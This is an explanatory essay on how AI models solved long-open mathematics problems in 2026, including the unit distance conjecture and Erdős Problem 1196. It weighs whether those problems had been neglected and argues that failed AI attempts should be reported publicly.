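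The chain is easiest to describe in its downward version, which moves from *n* to *n*/*q* with probability log *p*/log *n*, where *q* is a divisor of *n* and a power of a prime *p*. From 12 it moves to 4 with probability log 3/log 12, or 44%, and to 6 or to 3 with probability log 2/log 12, or 28% each. The probabilities add up to 100% because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The weights log *p* are values of the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of primes. An upward version that starts at 1 hits each large *n* with almost exactly the right probability, whatever its prime factors.

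Since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935, earlier work had in effect used a different procedure, which always divides by the largest prime factor, so 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. As Tao explains on his blog, What's new (2026), this version loses a constant factor. It hits some numbers with only about 56% of the required probability, which gives a limit of 1.78 instead of 1. Lichtman improved on this by also tracking the second-largest prime factor. He had long thought of continuing to the third and beyond, but each step added a variable to an already complicated optimisation problem.

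Tao told Scientific American that the people who worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that it may have been easier than expected. Repeat runs provide some evidence for this. After a participant in the discussion on Bloom's site wondered whether the proof was a lucky hit among thousands of unreported attempts, the company Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times, asking it not to search the internet. Tao read the answers quickly and found that eight runs claimed a proof, each taking between 38 and 67 minutes. None of the ten used the von Mangoldt procedure, but almost all looked for a random chain that hits every number often enough, an idea familiar from combinatorics since the 1960s.

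Problem 1196 was therefore not neglected, and it was not especially hard for someone who started in the right place. The same model can probably find the proof most of the time, which suggests the result was not a fluke, although Tao counted claimed proofs and had not checked them all in detail.

### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem (Problem 90) had received far more attention. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0 the number of pairs stays below *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> once *n* is large enough. The best upper bound, a constant times *n*<sup>4/3</sup>, dates from 1984.

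*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the AI proof and comments on it. Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős offered $300 for a solution in 1982 and later $500. On 16 April 2026, Bloom listed it among his top ten Erdős problems, partly to correct people who assumed that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and open only because nobody had tried them. OpenAI announced its model's disproof on 20 May.

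Some earlier attempts became public only after the announcement. A week after it, Senger (2026) published *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, which describes work done mostly between 2015 and 2021. He had tried to show that the 1984 bound can be improved, got stuck, and released his notes because of the new interest in the problem. Until then, a count of published attempts would have missed his.

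The disproof generalises Erdős's grid. A grid point can be written as a complex number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The prime 5 factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5. This number lies one unit from 0, so two points that differ by it are one unit apart. Using more primes that factor this way gives more such differences, but it also requires a finer grid with more points, so the gain is small.

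OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. It used a sequence of number fields, which are made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions, and let their degree, a measure of their size, grow without limit. In a suitable field of degree 2*f*, a fixed prime can break into *f* pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair produces exponentially many numbers of length one. The resulting points form a lattice in 2*f* dimensions, and projecting it onto the plane keeps the unit distances.

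The number of points also grows exponentially, so the proof has to compare the two growth rates. Alon and colleagues show that there are fixed numbers *B* > *A* > 1 for which the set has at most *A<sup>f</sup>* points and at least *B<sup>f</sup>*/2 unit distances, so the number of unit distances is at least half of *n*<sup>log *B*/log *A*</sup>. This exponent is greater than 1 and does not shrink as *f* grows, which contradicts the conjecture. In their worked example, the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. Senger reports that Will Sawin has since raised it to about 1.014, still far below 4/3.

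### Why specialists missed the construction

Bloom says finding this construction required several unlikely things at once. A good mathematician had to spend significant time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough class field theory to finish the argument.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten people who seriously work on the problem tries to disprove it, one in ten thinks number fields are worth exploring, and one in ten knows the necessary theory. If these are independent, only one person in a thousand meets all three conditions. Even if 100 people had seriously worked on the problem, there would be a 90% chance that none of them met all three. The conditions are probably not independent, since someone who knows class field theory is more likely to think of number fields. But the example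 shows how a problem can have a long history of failed attempts and still have a promising approach that nobody has tried.

Belief in the unit distance conjecture seems to have mattered most. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. He had become more confident in the conjecture because it implies the distinct distances conjecture, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had almost completely proved, and he believed both were true. By contrast, Arul Shankar reports that OpenAI's model spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample.

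Those who did try number fields had a good reason to stop. Sawin explains that the natural first step is to replace Erdős's number system with another fixed one and let the number of primes grow. Every such system gives the same bound as the original, to leading order, so nothing suggests that a sequence of larger and larger systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman briefly tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He also considered letting the degree grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work. This was not a serious attempt in the sense used here, and it is the only earlier attempt at a disproof that he and the other eight mathematicians mention in their remarks.

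### Neglected problems and neglected approaches

An approach is neglected if few or no qualified people have seriously pursued it, even if many people have worked on the problem in other ways. Algebraic number theory and the search for a counterexample were both neglected approaches to the unit distance problem. For Problem 1196, the neglected approach was a different way of choosing divisors.

People had also settled well-known questions with short, clever arguments before AI did. Daniel Litt mentions Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Litt thinks such cases have been rare but expects many more to turn up. He suggests that people may miss these arguments because they settle on a poor approach or a false belief about the answer, or because the solution needs ideas from a field most of them don't know. He therefore thinks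 mathematics has missed some good results because of specialisation.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who checked the unit distance proof could have found a counterexample themselves in a similar amount of time. But before the AI result, nobody had a particular reason to bring them together or look for a counterexample. If Wood is right, solving the problem depended more on choosing a good direction than on unusual technical power. Still, choosing the direction is part of solving a problem, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

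Gowers suggests a more precise measure of a proof's difficulty, based on the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down, an expert without them could try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities, so the measure would be something like 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*, where *t* is the time needed to finish the proof with the hints. "Look for a counterexample" might be a single bit, though it should count for more if nearly everyone believes the conjecture. Gowers guesses, while admitting that he is "speculating wildly", that the unit distance proof needs a fairly short set of hints and Guth and Katz's proof a much longer one.

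In May, Gowers took this as a sign that AI might be especially good at problems whose proofs have low complexity in this sense, because it can draw on nearly all of mathematics and spend time on unlikely ideas. He doubted that AI would stay limited to such problems. He expected it to solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

Every new proof uses an argument that nobody had completed before, so one could say of any solved problem that people had neglected the right approach. This explanation is informative only if there is separate evidence of neglect, such as tools that were already in print, a proof that experts find short, or testimony that people avoided a direction. The unit distance problem has all of these. A proof that first had to develop a large new theory would not count as a neglected approach.

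### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

On 1 August OpenAI published results that an internal version of its Astra model had found on ten more problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the problems as open for at least a decade with no progress on the main result. The results include a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settles a central question in group theory, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain groups are determined by algebras built from them. Three of the problems, 146, 180 and 183, are in Bloom's database.

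A problem can go a decade without progress because nobody tries to solve it, so a lack of progress is not in itself evidence against neglect. Problems 146 and 183, at least, were well studied before AI solved them. OpenAI says that all ten problems were of substantial interest to their fields, which makes neglect unlikely for most of them, though mathematicians can be interested in a problem without working on it much.

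Some of the ten results settle a question completely, while others, such as new upper bounds on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions, improve on what was known. The website Human Progress quotes a more modest version of OpenAI's announcement, in which each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on" a longstanding problem. That version omits the condition about a decade.

According to OpenAI, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 per problem. Willison (2026), in a post on *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, read the figure as up to $2,000 per problem. Both estimates cover only the solved problems, and Willison noted that OpenAI had not said how many the model had failed to solve.

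### The October release and its denominator

OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 papers on 372 problems. This time the number of problems tried was also reported, at about 4,000. The table uses the shares that Leech and colleagues report from OpenAI's claims, and the counts are approximate.

| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 372 | Share of all 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | 234 | 63% | 6% |
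| Solved in special cases | 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Other results | 38 | 10% | 1% |
| No result announced | 3,628 | | 91% |

The success rate is 9% if every result counts and 6% if only full solutions count. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most did not follow the pattern of the unit distance problem. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

OpenAI's model solved prominent problems at least twice as often as less prominent ones, the opposite of what we would expect if neglect were the main reason for its success. Of the 372 problems, 90 are among the 500 that ProofAtlas ranks as most important, a rate of at least 18% even if OpenAI posed all 500 to its model. The other 282 results came from at least 3,500 problems, a rate of about 8% at most. The comparison is weakened by the fact that language models made the ranking, and some of the 90 results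 may cover only special cases. OpenAI may also have used more computing on famous problems. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, but OpenAI says that its result on the Riemann zeta function did not come from the standard procedure.

Specialists' reactions also fit poorly with the idea that these problems were neglected. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, writes that the release solved "almost all the major open problems in my field". These included whether Thompson's group *F* is amenable, a problem Wu had tried many times with ChatGPT. This is one person's reaction on the day after the announcement, but a specialist would be the first to notice if nobody cared about the solved problems.

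Neglected approaches still explain some of the October results. One result concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which is whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. According to Leech and colleagues, the fraction version remained open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. OpenAI's 62-page proof doesn't use such a definition, though it relies on two other new results in the release.

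OpenAI's solutions to two other problems both used a trick from ergodic theory that replaces a geometric space with a more flexible object. Roman Sauer, a specialist who had used the trick in a few unexpected places himself, recognized it in both solutions and says the two problems could hardly be further apart. The trick had already been published, but few people would have thought of applying it to both.

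The figure of 4,000 doesn't show how OpenAI chose the problems. Henry Wilton, another mathematician who responded to the release, objected that OpenAI had not shared this or how often its attempts failed. The total reported by Leech and colleagues gives only an overall failure rate. If OpenAI picked problems that seemed suited to its model, 9% is too high an estimate for open problems in general. Leech and colleagues also mention a much higher rate, 45%, from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Nobody can tell what caused the gap without knowing how the problem lists and budgets differed.

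OpenAI published the prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, readers cannot tell whether the prompt included a hint about which approach to take. This matters for a problem like unit distances, where "look for a counterexample" would have been a valuable one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. Alpöge proved it in November with Anthropic's models. Number theorists had worked on it since the nineteenth century, so it had not stayed open for lack of attention.

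In a 199-page paper in OpenAI's October release, OpenAI's model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians had excluded only a thin region that narrows towards nothing. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, said nobody had expected such a strong partial result without a proof of the full hypothesis. The paper combines two existing methods of comparison and proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with given prime factors. After so much work on the problem, the fact that nobody had made this combination work is better evidence of difficulty than of neglect, although one could call the approach neglected.

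### What "open" means after machine attempts

Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from AI systems going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them, which he calls a "vast expansion of the attention aimed at mathematical problems". A problem that no person has seriously tried may now have had several attempts by a strong AI system. If those attempts failed, the problem is less likely to be easy, just as it would be if several people had tried and failed.

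This works only if someone publishes the failures. About 3,600 of the problems that OpenAI posed are still open, as far as the release shows. If OpenAI named them, readers would know that one of the strongest models of October 2026 had tried each one and failed. Without the names, readers can't distinguish these problems from ones the model was never given.

A useful record would also give the model and the budget. In July, Epoch AI specified that each model tested on its benchmark of open problems gets four runs per problem, with up to one million output tokens per run and access to Python, a command line and web search. These rules make it clear what a failure means, whereas "AI couldn't solve it" might refer to a free chatbot that somebody asked once. Wu's attempts on Thompson's group failed before OpenAI succeeded, and he suspects that he lacked the newest model or enough tokens.

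An AI model's failure to solve a problem becomes outdated much faster than a person's. If a specialist spent a year on a problem in 1990 and failed, that is still evidence about the methods of 1990, many of which people still use. An AI failure from early 2026 may be weak evidence of what a model released six months later can do. Several failures by one model are also weaker evidence than the same number by different people, because the model's attempts share the same training and probably many of the same weaknesses.

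AI had also covered some fields less than others. In May, Bloom told Physics World, in *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), that to his knowledge AI had not yet done anything interesting in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. The October release covered most broad areas, but in fields where few people have run AI systems, some problems may still be untried by AI or by anyone. Litt says that algebraic and arithmetic geometry has so few practitioners that arguably all its problems lack attention.

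Even a complete list of failures would not show which approaches a model had tried. After Price posted the solution to Problem 1196, readers found that the published summary of the model's reasoning did not mention the von Mangoldt function, the central idea of the proof. They could not tell where the idea came from or why the model had kept it while dropping others. A bare report of a failed run contains even less information than that summary.

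The participant who had worried about lucky hits proposed that people who want to run a model repeatedly on a problem announce this beforehand and commit to reporting the result either way. Wood raises the related concern that one correct proof does not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

Better records would also help show where the ability of these systems stops, which the 2026 results have made harder to determine. Gowers asks whether mathematicians can still identify something they can do and AI cannot. He expects they could show at most that people do some things more efficiently, and says even this "isn't obviously true". The most direct evidence would be published AI failures on problems that people later solve, but these will be hard to find if companies report only successes.

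Good problems for such tests may also become scarce. Wilton calls open problems "a resource that the mathematical community developed over decades or even centuries". They give a field long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Mathematicians can pose new problems, but nobody has tried to solve those yet, so it takes years to find out whether they are hard.

Mathematicians may also become less willing to share ideas and unfinished work. In September, Tao warned that incentives may now favour "no longer sharing any promising research directions with the broader community", which he thinks would do serious long-term damage to mathematics (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *Open problems, open mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Auffinger (2026) reports that some colleagues have told him they will stop posting papers on arXiv, and that he now advises his students to be extra careful about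 sharing unfinished work. Most failed attempts were already known only from conversation or from notes like Senger's. If mathematicians share less in either way, it will become harder to find out whether people have seriously tried a problem.
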